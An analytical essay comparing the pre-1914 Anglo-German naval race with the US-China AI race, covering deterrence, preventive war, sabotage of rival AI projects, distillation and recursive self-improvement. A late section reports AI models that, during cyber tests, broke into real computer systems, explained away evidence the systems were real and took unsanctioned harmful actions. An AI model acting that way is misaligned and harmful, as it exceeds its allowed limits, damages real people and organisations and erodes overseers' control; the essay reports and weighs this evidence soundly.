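| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service, August 1914 | 29 | 17 | 1.7 |
| In service or under construction, August 1914 | 45 | 26 | 1.7 |
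| Present at the Battle of Jutland, May 1916 | 37 | 21 | 1.8 |
| Average naval spending as a share of national product | 1.75% | about 0.7% | 2.5 |

Britain's 29 ships were almost a third of the 92 that the European powers, the United States and Japan had built by then, according to 1914-1918-online. Britain had 12 more ships than Germany. At £2 million to £3 million each, those 12 cost £24 million to £36 million, less than the Royal Navy's budget for 1914.

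Britain and Germany had economies of about the same size, so Skold's averages imply that the gap in spending was wider than the gap in ships. Britain spent part of the difference on cruisers and overseas squadrons, which Germany needed much less.

Historians can date the end of the race to about 1912 because Berlin was by then shifting money to the army, and Churchill had promised two British ships for every one that Germany added to its existing naval law. In August 1914 Germany had 26 ships, finished and unfinished, or 58% of Britain's 45, and Tirpitz wanted 67%. If Germany had ordered ten more and Britain had replied with 20, the figure would have fallen to 55%. Tirpitz could reach his ratio only if Britain broke its promise, which it could afford to keep.

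### What the victory brought

Winning might have ended the race, prevented a war, or helped Britain to prevail if war came.

Britain's lead did not quite end the race. When war broke out, Britain still had 16 capital ships under construction and Germany had nine. Britain no longer had to fear that Germany would overtake it, but it had to keep paying for new ships to stay ahead.

The victory did not prevent war either. In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, Russia mobilised to support Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia and then on France. Britain joined on 4 August, after the German army invaded Belgium.

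Battleships could not stop an army from crossing Belgium. German planners hoped to defeat France in about six weeks, and a blockade would take much longer to hurt Germany. Bethmann Hollweg also hoped until the last days of July that Britain would stay out. He could judge what Britain was able to do by counting its ships, but not whether it would fight for France.

In his foreword to Skold's book, the defence analyst Phillip Karber says one of its most powerful lessons is that war came even though Britain had won the naval race. The lesson is sound but limited. Britain's lead may still have deterred a direct German attack on Britain, though it is hard to find evidence about a war that did not happen.

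Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war. Some think it turned Britain against Germany and towards France. Others note that the race had eased by 1914, and they give more weight to the land arms race and the Balkans.

The fleet was most useful once the fighting began. The Royal Navy closed both exits from the North Sea and cut off most of Germany's overseas trade. Old cruisers and armed passenger liners did much of the work of stopping merchant ships, while the dreadnoughts waited in Scotland in case the German fleet came out to attack the blockading ships. The resulting shortages helped wear Germany down, although historians dispute how much of the hunger was due to the blockade rather than German mismanagement. Even so, the war lasted four years, and Britain needed a huge army and powerful allies to win it.

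### Submarines, mines and the wrong yardstick

In September 1914 one German submarine sank three old British cruisers in under two hours and killed more than 1,400 men. The next month a mine sank HMS Audacious, a dreadnought a year old. Admiral John Jellicoe, who commanded the British battle fleet, then told the Admiralty that he would not chase a retreating German fleet, in case it led him over mines and submarines.

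The worst danger came from attacks on merchant ships. In April 1917 German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, and Jellicoe, by then head of the navy, feared that Britain could not go on. Losses fell after the navy began escorting merchant ships in convoys. Germany had started the war with only about 30 submarines, and hardly anyone had counted them when comparing the two fleets. HMS Dreadnought missed the Battle of Jutland because it was being refitted. According to 1914-1918-online, its one success was ramming and sinking a submarine in March 1915.

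The number of dreadnoughts was a poor guide to whether Britain could feed itself, but it was a good guide to who would win a fleet battle. That mattered because if the German fleet had controlled the North Sea, British liners could not have kept up the blockade, and destroyers could not have protected the convoys for long.

Germany turned to submarine attacks on merchant shipping partly because its battleships could not defeat the British fleet. A country that is behind on the usual measure of strength has the most reason to look for a different weapon, so that measure may become less useful just when the leader feels safe.

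### What an American lead is supposed to secure

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has made some of the largest claims about the AI race. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," he said in April, according to Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. Seth (2026) reported a similar warning in June in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. By September he was saying there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026). A fuller account of the same event, 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026), adds that he thought even a $1.5 trillion defence budget would not matter if China pulled ahead.

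These remarks concern the consequences of losing and hardly describe what winning would bring. Bessent was more specific in May, when he said that Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He may be right, but two further summits have produced a regular dialogue and no published limits. A lead can persuade a rival to negotiate without determining what it will agree to, as Britain found with Bethmann Hollweg.

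Anthropic gives a much more detailed account in its May 2026 paper. It wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, so that China would not match that year's new models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies could use the time to set rules for AI. Anthropic also expects the lead to deter aggression, attract allies, and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI and trade. The allies would buy American AI, which would strengthen the lead. Anthropic describes the competition as a continuing contest with no finish line, and does not claim that any of this would end it.

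It does expect a large lead to make the competition safer. If Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. The full-information case in *Racing to the Precipice* supports this, since the leader can take more care when its rival is further behind. But Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI. Even if both were two years ahead of every Chinese company, they would be as close to each other as they are now.

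An American lead in AI might fail to deter China, just as Britain's naval lead failed to deter Germany in 1914. Better models would discourage an invasion of Taiwan only if Chinese leaders believed that AI could affect the first days or weeks of fighting and that Washington would use it. Even a two-year lead might not change their minds if they expected a quick victory or thought the United States would stay out.

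In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee any economic or military benefit. A country has to develop AI, deploy it, gain a specific advantage from it, and then turn that advantage into a larger victory while an opponent tries to prevent this. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some cases. In others, he thinks the lead will be too small or too brief, or something other than AI will be the limiting factor.

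Tirpitz's plan failed at its last step, when his ships threatened Britain but won no concessions. Britain's plan for a blockade was sounder, because the German surface fleet had no good way to break the blockade.

RAND, an American think tank, has published a strategy called "Freedom of Action" that avoids betting on a decisive lead. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, its aim is to preserve the ability to secure American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence "with agency". RAND lists five things that nobody yet knows:

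- how soon AI will become too dangerous to be worth building
- whether people and advanced AI can live together stably
- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether a government can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad

RAND thinks going it alone may be sensible if a decisive lead is possible and the United States could keep it. If AI spreads too easily for that, no country will be able to dictate terms to the others. RAND would therefore spend money now on measures that would mostly be useful whoever was ahead: safety research, ways to monitor computing power and verify agreements, reform of the security services, and emergency plans.

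Keeping options open also takes money and attention away from the race itself. If the first country to reach superintelligence gained permanent control, a country that hedged might come second. RAND's approach looks best if that outcome is unlikely, or if hurrying towards it is too dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, argues that an all-out race driven by belief in such control is itself a serious threat to American security.

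Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies building advanced AI, thinks current American policy is closer to simple acceleration, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on brakes or seatbelts.

### Frontier models or adoption?

Counting only frontier models may repeat the mistake of counting only dreadnoughts. Anthropic considers the models the most important part of the contest but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster in its economy and security services. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind, yet China gets more out of them.

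Anthropic expects very rapid military use of advanced AI and says a government could field a new capability, such as coordinating a swarm of drones, in "weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, those with uses across the whole economy, and found that all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through eye-catching weapons.

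Ding also doubts that China would be better at adopting AI. China has strong cloud companies, but the share of its businesses that use cloud computing is half the American share. He thinks the US military probably leads the world in using private firms' cloud services. If cloud computing is a fair guide to AI, the United States is ahead on adoption as well as on models. But it is only a rough guide, because a factory can install AI in its machines without moving its other software to the cloud.

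Recent evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. After the makers of the Firefox browser got access to Mythos, they fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. That is far faster than Ding's history would suggest. But Graylin describes the American military planning operations with a model 20 months old, which suggests that armed forces are much slower. Businesses fall somewhere in between. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, almost a quarter of companies already using AI reported at least moderate use of AI agents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites the survey and adds that only one company in five had a mature system for governing the agents.

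A reader of Ding's newsletter objected that he does not take seriously the chance that AI will improve very rapidly, including by improving itself. Unlike electric motors, AI agents might help a factory reorganise itself around them. Ding replied by citing an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product. The three engineers still had to redesign their jobs, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. This is good evidence that adoption takes effort, but weaker evidence about later models, which may do more of the cleaning up themselves.

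The right measure therefore depends on the use. A few months' lead in models could matter a great deal for finding software flaws, where a small team can use a new model at once. For military supply or factory work, an organisation's ability to change its routines matters more. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the benefits of export controls shrink, and the risk that they push China to build its own chip industry becomes more serious.

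Jackson argues that the winner will be whoever accumulates the most benefit from adopting AI after subtracting the damage from accidents. In an invented example, a leader gains 10 units a year from advanced AI and loses 4 to accidents and misuse. A follower starts two years later with the same gains but loses only 2 a year. The leader is 12 units ahead when the follower starts, and the gap then shrinks by 2 units a year, so the follower catches up after six years. If the leader's head start were one year, catching up would take three. The example assumes that the leader's early start does not make its later gains grow faster. If AI helps to build better AI, that assumption may fail and the follower may never catch up.

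### Would losing have been worse?

Britain had good reason to win the naval race even though winning did not bring peace. It imported most of its food, and in 1917 German submarines came close to starving it while the Royal Navy still controlled the surface of the sea. A superior German fleet could have stopped food imports directly, kept the British army from crossing to France, or escorted an invasion. Bessent's warnings make more sense as an argument that a lead can be worth the effort if it prevents a disaster, even if it leaves the country no better off than before.

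This argument supports staying ahead but does not establish how large the lead should be. Even without the four extra dreadnoughts of 1909, Britain would probably have stayed well ahead. Anthropic would reply that a narrow lead in AI is dangerous because it encourages companies to cut corners, and that the lead should therefore be larger than protection from China alone requires.

It is also unclear how bad losing would be. Anthropic says, for example, that if a Chinese company had developed Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had early access to a system that can find and combine software flaws, and could have used it against American infrastructure. Ding grants that Chinese law might require companies to share such flaws with the government, but he finds the rules ambiguous and is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

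China has been behind, and when Mythos appeared, a Chinese security analyst compared it to a Gatling gun facing people who were still sharpening their swords. China's armed forces still did not become irrelevant, whereas Bessent's remarks suggest that America's would if the positions were reversed. But China was only months behind, and a country two years behind a much more capable model could have far more to fear.

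## The Thucydides Trap and the risk of preventive action

A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead may decide to fight before that happens. The best-known warning about such wars is the Thucydides Trap, Harvard political scientist Graham Allison's term for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The ancient historian Thucydides wrote that the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made war between them inevitable.

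### Sixteen rivalries and twelve wars

Allison's team looked for every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen, twelve of which ended in war. According to the center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team took its cases from standard histories and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. The team counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year.

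Allison concluded from this record that war between the United States and China is more likely than not. *Thucydides and the Tragedy of Athens*, Maurer's (2017) review of Allison's book, quotes Allison calling Germany's challenge to Britain the "closest analogue" to the present rivalry.

In 2019 Allison applied the idea to AI in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest. He expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years before China caught up and quickly passed it. His evidence included China's lead in mobile payments and facial recognition, its patents, and its three computer science graduates for every American one. He also thought that brainpower mattered more in AI than computing power. Seven years later American companies still have the strongest models, largely because they have more chips. Allison had qualified his forecast by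 saying that major breakthroughs would favour the United States and that China's advantage lay in applying known methods.

### What Xi means by it

Xi Jinping rejected the idea of a trap during a visit to the United States in 2015. Maurer writes that Chinese state media at the time treated it as part of a "China Threat Theory" spread by the country's enemies. Xi has since adopted the phrase. De Guzman (2026) reports in *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap’* that he raised it with President Trump in Beijing in May 2026, asking whether their countries could avoid drifting towards war. In Washington that September, Xi said that the trap "can be overcome". Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, considers these words perhaps the most consequential of the visit.

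Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, took Xi to mean that China was rising and the United States declining, and found it strange that Trump let this pass (Hilden, *Trump labeled 'weird' as Xi delivers blunt warning right to his face*). In his opening remarks, Trump recalled that the two countries had been allies in the Second World War (Garekar, 2026, *Trump, Xi urge pursuit of common ground as they meet*). Xi's words could also be read as a friendlier request that Washington make room for China without a fight. In both readings, China is the country gaining ground. That is doubtful in AI, where Chinese developers are short of chips and may fall further behind.

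### How much can sixteen cases prove?

A group at New York University that tried to replicate the study found that it never formally defines a "rising" or a "ruling" power. The Belfer Center accepts that there is no agreed measure of national power. It answers the charge of selection bias by saying that it sought the "entire universe of cases", so there was no sample to bias. That answer works only if people agree on which cases belong in the universe, which depends on the undefined terms.

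Some of the boundaries between cases also look arbitrary, but a few coding decisions of this kind hardly change the result. The case file combines Japan's wars with China in 1894 and Russia in 1904 into one case, and Germany's rivalries with Britain and Russia before 1914 into another. Splitting both would give 14 wars in 18 cases, or 78% instead of 75%.

The lack of a comparison group is more damaging. To show that a rising power makes war more likely, Allison would need to know how often rivals fought when neither was gaining on the other. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) discusses a book by the political scientist Steve Chan, who identifies many great-power wars that happened without such a shift in power. At least four of Allison's twelve wars began before 1700, when European powers were fighting each other much of the time anyway. Both of his cases since 1945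 ended peacefully, but by then nuclear weapons had made war far more dangerous.

Allison concedes part of this criticism. According to Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, an appendix to Allison's book acknowledges that the cases might not withstand statistical scrutiny. The Belfer Center says the book aims to prevent a war rather than predict one. This is a fair answer to *Enough About the 'Thucydides Trap' Already*, which claims the theory assumes that nations cannot control their actions. Allison says that different choices would have led to different results. But if sixteen cases are too few for statistical analysis, they can't support his claim that war is more likely than not.

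### Britain and Germany, or Germany and Russia?

Germany overtook Britain in industry, but its navy never caught up. The case file gives Germany's share of world manufacturing as 4.8% in 1860 and 14.8% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9% to 13.6%. Before 1870 the German states made half as much steel as Britain, and by 1914 Germany made twice as much. If British fear of being overtaken at sea had caused the war, it would more likely have started in 1909 than in 1914.

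In 1914 the Germans were more afraid of Russia. Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan and adopted a "grand program" to enlarge its army, which observers expected to outnumber Germany's by three to one in 1917. French loans were also paying for railways that would let Russia mobilise in two weeks. German planners had assumed six weeks, about the time they thought they needed to defeat France before turning east.

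Some German leaders concluded that Germany should fight before its rivals grew stronger. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better", but Tirpitz asked for eighteen months' delay because the navy was not ready. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later wrote that in the spring of 1914 Moltke urged him to bring about a preventive war before Russia finished rearming. Historians disagree about how far such talk determined German policy that July.

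The Belfer Center calls this fear a second Thucydides Trap, which makes Germany a rising power relative to Britain and a ruling power relative to Russia. Europe had five or six great powers, so at least one pair was likely to fit the theory.

| Rivalry | Rising power, according to the case file | Side that feared growing weaker | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States, around 1900 | United States | Britain | Britain gave way |
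| Britain and Germany, before 1914 | Germany | Britain, most of all in 1909 | Britain outbuilt Germany, then fought it after the invasion of Belgium |
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | Russia | Germany | Germany declared war |
| United States and Japan, 1941 | Japan | Japan | Japan attacked |

An American who looks only at the first pair might decide to accommodate China. Allison admires how Britain did this with the United States, though Maurer objects that copying it would mean abandoning American allies in Asia. The second pair seems to support outbuilding the challenger, and the third is a reason for a leading power not to panic. Which country expects to be weaker later matters more than which is rising, since in 1941 the country that feared decline was the one Allison counts as rising.

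### Attacking before the balance shifts

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and a pre-emptive war because it thinks the enemy is about to attack. In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, Jack Levy, who studies the causes of war, treats preventive war by a declining state and aggression by a rising one as separate ways a shift in power can lead to war. He adds that a rising state would often do better to wait.

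A preventive war might seem worth fighting if a state expects to lose more by waiting than by fighting. Suppose two states are disputing something worth V. One of them would win a war with probability p today but only r later, and would lose c by fighting. In peacetime it holds a share worth pV, which matches its present strength. If it waits, there is a probability q that its rival will use its new strength to force that share down to rV. Waiting is then worth pV − q(p − r)V and fighting now is worth pV − c, so attacking is better only if q(p − r)V is greater than c.

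Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100 (V) and a war would bring losses of 15 (c). If the state's chance of winning will fall from 60% to 40%, it should attack only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will exploit the change. If its chance will fall to 10%, it need only be more than 30% sure. Because a larger expected fall lowers this threshold, believing that a lead in AI could be decisive is dangerous even if the belief is wrong. If the losses from a war would exceed the value of everything in dispute, as they almost certainly would in a nuclear war, the state should never attack.

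In late 1904 Admiral Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, meaning attack it in harbour in peacetime, as Britain had done to neutral Denmark's fleet in 1807. The King told him he must be mad. Fisher raised the idea again in 1908.

Germans took the danger seriously. In February 1905 newspapers reported a speech in which Arthur Lee, then a junior minister at the Admiralty, said that the Royal Navy would strike before the other side had time to read that war had been declared. In January 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming led parents in Kiel to keep their children home from school. Maurer quotes a memorandum in which Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow told the Kaiser that Germany had to be "patient and clever" for the next few years. He compared Germany to Athens, which had to finish its defensive walls before Sparta could stop it. The Kaiser replied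 that he had often used the same example.

Britain had little to gain from attacking the German fleet. It could outbuild Germany, so it had no reason to expect a much weaker position later. Sinking the ships would also have left the shipyards and Krupp's works intact, and the Reichstag would surely have paid for a new fleet.

### Would China move against Taiwan?

Ferguson argues that China may now be considering a first strike of its own. Xi might reasonably fear that the United States will use its AI lead for a devastating cyberattack, a risk that grows the longer he waits. His most obvious countermove would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC. Ferguson, following the historian Eyck Freymann, thinks China might be able to do this without an invasion or a blockade, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving Washington to decide whether to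 resist.

Prasad and Welch fear a Chinese move for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that if China briefly caught up with the United States and did not expect this to last, Xi might seize the chance to take Taiwan. They borrow the term "temporal claustrophobia" from the Cornell historian Nick Mulder, who uses it for the feeling among leaders of declining nations that they must act now or never. To reduce the risk, they propose a larger American lead, which Ferguson thinks could provoke Xi.

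Both arguments depend on what Beijing expects to happen. If China were a year behind and expected the gap to stay the same, it would not be losing its chance to act. But if Washington set out to widen the gap to two years, China would have a reason to act before the gap grew. Prasad and Welch's remedy would therefore be riskiest while the United States was carrying it out.

One of Mulder's examples also counts against export controls on chips. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to become more dependent on it, and the Belfer Center describes the American oil embargo of that August as the final straw. Chip controls put similar pressure on China, though the pressure is weaker because China can make some chips itself. China would also have to fear nuclear retaliation if it attacked, which Japan did not.

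Ferguson's scenario has problems too. TSMC's factories need foreign machines, parts and specialists, so they might stop working if China captured them, though China might still gain by cutting off the American supply. Ferguson has little evidence about Xi's thinking. He cites an article in which China's minister of state security calls for more research into the risks of frontier technologies, but that is far from a plan to seize the Taiwan Strait. Ferguson also points out that AI did not help the United States reopen the Strait of Hormuz after Iran closed it. If the Chinese have noticed this, they have less reason to think an American lead in AI would leave them helpless.

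Since Ferguson's paper appeared in June, Xi and Trump have met twice, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan among the questions the September meeting left unresolved. China has not moved against the island, but a few months is too short a time to say much about a fear that would build over years.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

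In 2019 Allison wondered whether an AI race would end in a stalemate like the one between nuclear powers, but he could not find an equivalent. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed one with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy*, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. This threat should deter states from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already more or less in this position, and want governments to make it safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

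The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss, but a state following this plan would have to attack first, based on what it thought its rival was about to achieve. This would be preventive war of the kind Fisher proposed, though perhaps on a very small scale.

It would also need to know when its rival was close. Suppose that the rival is close to a decisive lead in 50 of every 1,000 intelligence assessments. Analysts notice 40 of these, but they also raise a false alarm in a tenth of the other 950. Only 40 of the resulting 135 alarms, or about 30%, are real. These numbers are invented, but the Admiralty got its forecast badly wrong in 1909, even though battleships are easier to count than AI progress is to measure.

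The proposal treats the full automation of AI research as the clearest warning sign, but that automation is happening gradually. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, and no government is known to have responded with sabotage. A state that waits for full automation may act too late, but if it sets an earlier threshold, its rival may already have passed it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that a deterrent does not need a precise trigger, since uncertainty might make governments cautious. But it might also lead them to hide their best models, disperse their data centres and speed up development, which would leave their rivals with worse intelligence and less time to act on it.

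Sabotage does not always lead to war. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran did not go to war over it. But Iran was much weaker than either country and had no nuclear weapons, while China and the United States both have them. Preventive action may not stop a determined rival for long. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by starting a larger nuclear programme in secret.

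## Where battleships and AI differ

Many people expect the AI race to have a permanent winner, whereas the dreadnought race could have restarted even if Admiral Fisher had sunk the German fleet in harbour, because Germany could have built another. AI developers can also copy each other's work far more easily than shipbuilders could, and AI may harm its own developers. It is also useful to almost everyone, not only to navies as battleships were.

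### Does the race have a finish line?

Prasad and Welch divide races into definite and indefinite ones. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish line that settles the winner for good, regardless of who was ahead halfway. An indefinite race has no end and any lead can be reversed, so competitors must constantly worry about their position relative to the others. They class both the naval race and AI as indefinite. The White House's AI Action Plan instead compares AI to the space race, which ended clearly with the Moon landing. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object to that comparison because AI has no such endpoint.

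Like competition in AI, the naval race had no finish line, but Prasad and Welch are wrong that Germany had four dreadnoughts to Britain's two by 1908. *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914* lists ships by year of completion and shows no German dreadnoughts before 1909. A question to the navy minister in Hansard's *Naval Programmes* (1908) gives August 1909 as the date the first, the Nassau, would enter service.

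The figures of four and two match the number of ships each country ordered in its 1908 programme, according to a table in Kelley Ross's web article *Dreadnought*. Prasad and Welch may have mistaken one year's orders for whole fleets.

| What is counted, including battlecruisers | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Ships in service at the end of 1908 | at least 3 | 0 |
| Ships in the 1908 programme | 2 | 4 |
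| Ships in all programmes up to 1908 | 12 | 9 |
| Armoured ships provided for "since 1905", as of July 1909 | 12 | 14 |

The last row comes from an answer McKenna gave in Parliament (Hansard 1909). It seems to leave out Britain's 1905 programme, which included Dreadnought and three battlecruisers. Adding those four ships puts Britain ahead by 16 to 14.

Britain led throughout the naval race, so the race cannot show what happens when a leader falls behind, which is the danger Prasad and Welch warn about. They also say that Germany could have answered one British dreadnought with two, but Germany could not afford to. The way the race ended better supports their advice to stay ahead at all times, because war broke out on a date nobody had planned for and each navy had to fight with the ships it had.

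### Could self-improvement make a lead permanent?

The main reason to expect a permanent lead in AI is recursive self-improvement. A leader with better models can do better research, which produces still better models. If a follower stays exactly six months behind, for example, how much this helps the leader depends on how fast the models improve.

| How often capability doubles | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
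|---|---|
| Every year | 1.4 times |
| Every three months | 4 times |
| Every month | 64 times |

The faster AI improves, the larger the advantage a six-month lead gives. But the follower still reaches the leader's present level six months later, so the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the follower or to take resources the follower needs. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting military victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Graylin thinks that even the first country to build superintelligence could lose its advantage within weeks or months, unless it was willing to use an untested system in an all-out attack.

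Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improvement would keep speeding up. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, and in AI each equal gain in performance has tended to require several times as much compute as the last. They expect hardware, factories and electricity to limit progress, which would give competitors time to catch up.

The evidence since they wrote in May 2026 is mostly against them on speed. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by then, and OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster in 2026 than in earlier years. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. But several companies are speeding up together. OpenAI and Anthropic still held the top two places in November, so faster research had not yet given either a lasting lead.

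If AI self-improvement let one country shut the other out, the naval race would understate the danger of losing. Germany lost its fleet after 1918 and built another within twenty years, but the loser of an AI race might not get a second chance. If hardware remains the limit, Britain's experience is more relevant, because the country that can build more has the advantage. Arbel and Tokson think this could help China, which has plenty of electricity, but for now China's shortage of chips is much worse than America's shortage of power.

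### What competitors can copy

Germany could see from HMS Dreadnought that an all-big-gun ship with turbines would work, but it took almost three years after Dreadnought entered service to commission the Nassau, which did not have turbines. DeepSeek, by contrast, matched the main idea of OpenAI's o1 in four months. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI had said little about its methods, but competitors could tell from the release that the approach was worth pursuing.

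AI developers can also copy from a finished product through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Shipyards had no equivalent way to learn how to build a dreadnought. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, ran distillation campaigns involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could have passed as ordinary customers.

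Anthropic has a stake in this dispute. Graylin thinks Americans exaggerate how much Chinese progress depends on copying. He says researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that most laboratories distil each other's models. Americans also copy Chinese work. The coding company Cursor presented its Composer 2 model as its own, but it turned out to be Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with further training.

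Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind. An invented example shows that it can both speed up a competitor and widen the lead. The leader improves by 10 points a month. The follower improves by 6 points a month on its own and also closes a tenth of the gap each month by copying. The gap settles at 40 points, where copying adds 4 points a month and the follower improves as fast as the leader. If the leader speeds up to 12 points a month, the gap widens to 60 points, but the follower eventually improves by 12 points a month too. Without copying, the gap would keep growing.

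Copying weakens the lesson that a country which builds faster will pull steadily ahead, but it has much less effect on the lesson about industrial capacity. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because both technologies require huge investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. China can learn from American models much faster than it can learn to make the chips that run them.

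Theft could make copying even faster. Arbel and Tokson think a model in a private company's data centre is easier to steal than nuclear secrets in a government facility. Graylin mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos. But a stolen model soon goes out of date, so a thief without chips or researchers would have to keep stealing newer models to keep up.

### When the product endangers its builder

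Dreadnoughts were dangerous to their own crews. HMS Vanguard exploded at anchor in July 1917, killing more than 800 men. But a battleship could not pursue an objective by means its officers had not chosen, as an advanced AI system might, and an explosion on one ship did not endanger the whole country.

AI developers have less control over what they build than battleship builders did. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation it also blamed the models, which had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had continued their tasks when this could do harm.

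Anthropic had not seen signs of problems this serious in tests before release. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure was about 30% for two newer models.

In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI has had incidents too, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that both companies' models seemed to be trying to finish their assigned tests rather than pursuing independent goals.

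These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet predict how their models will behave, though they only weakly suggest that the models have goals of their own. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Loss of control usually means AI that nobody can correct or stop, and nothing like that happened here. Still, a more capable model with the same faults could do much more damage, and that damage would spread beyond the country that built it.

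### How a shared danger changes the incentives

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race. A country that races lowers its own payoff by 2. If only one races, it also gains 6 and its rival loses 6. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Each country that races also creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by *d*. The table shows the payoffs for one country.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
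|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −6 − d |
| It races | 4 − d | −2 − 2d |

A country gains 4 − *d* by racing instead of holding back, whatever the other country does. In a naval race, *d* is roughly zero, so both countries race and each loses 2. If *d* is 3, both still race, but each loses 8. Both prefer to hold back only when *d* is above 4. A moderate shared danger therefore makes a race more harmful without stopping it, because each country ignores the danger it creates for the other.

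Each country's beliefs about the danger also matter. If American leaders think *d* is 6 and Chinese leaders think it is 2, the Americans hold back and China races. This gives the Americans a reason to share evidence of danger. Grey's proposed exchange of naval information would have helped Britain stay ahead at the lowest cost, whereas evidence that advanced AI is hard to control gives both countries a reason to slow down. Anthropic has published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident from its own tests, and Chinese researchers can study it as easily as American researchers can.

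CNAS draws the opposite conclusion. It thinks China has a weak safety culture and that limited agreements may achieve less than spreading American AI faster than China spreads its own. In the example, *d* would then be larger when China races, so an American lead might make everyone safer. But the incidents Anthropic and Axios describe involved American models. Although that may be because American companies disclose more, the incidents are hardly evidence that American developers have the problem under control.

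Racing could also make AI more dangerous. Arbel and Tokson argue that it rewards companies for cutting tests short and pressures officials to hand decisions to AI agents because the agents are faster. Britain's policy of outbuilding Germany is a worse guide for AI than it looks, because extra dreadnoughts wasted money but did not make Britain's other ships harder to control.

### One purpose or many

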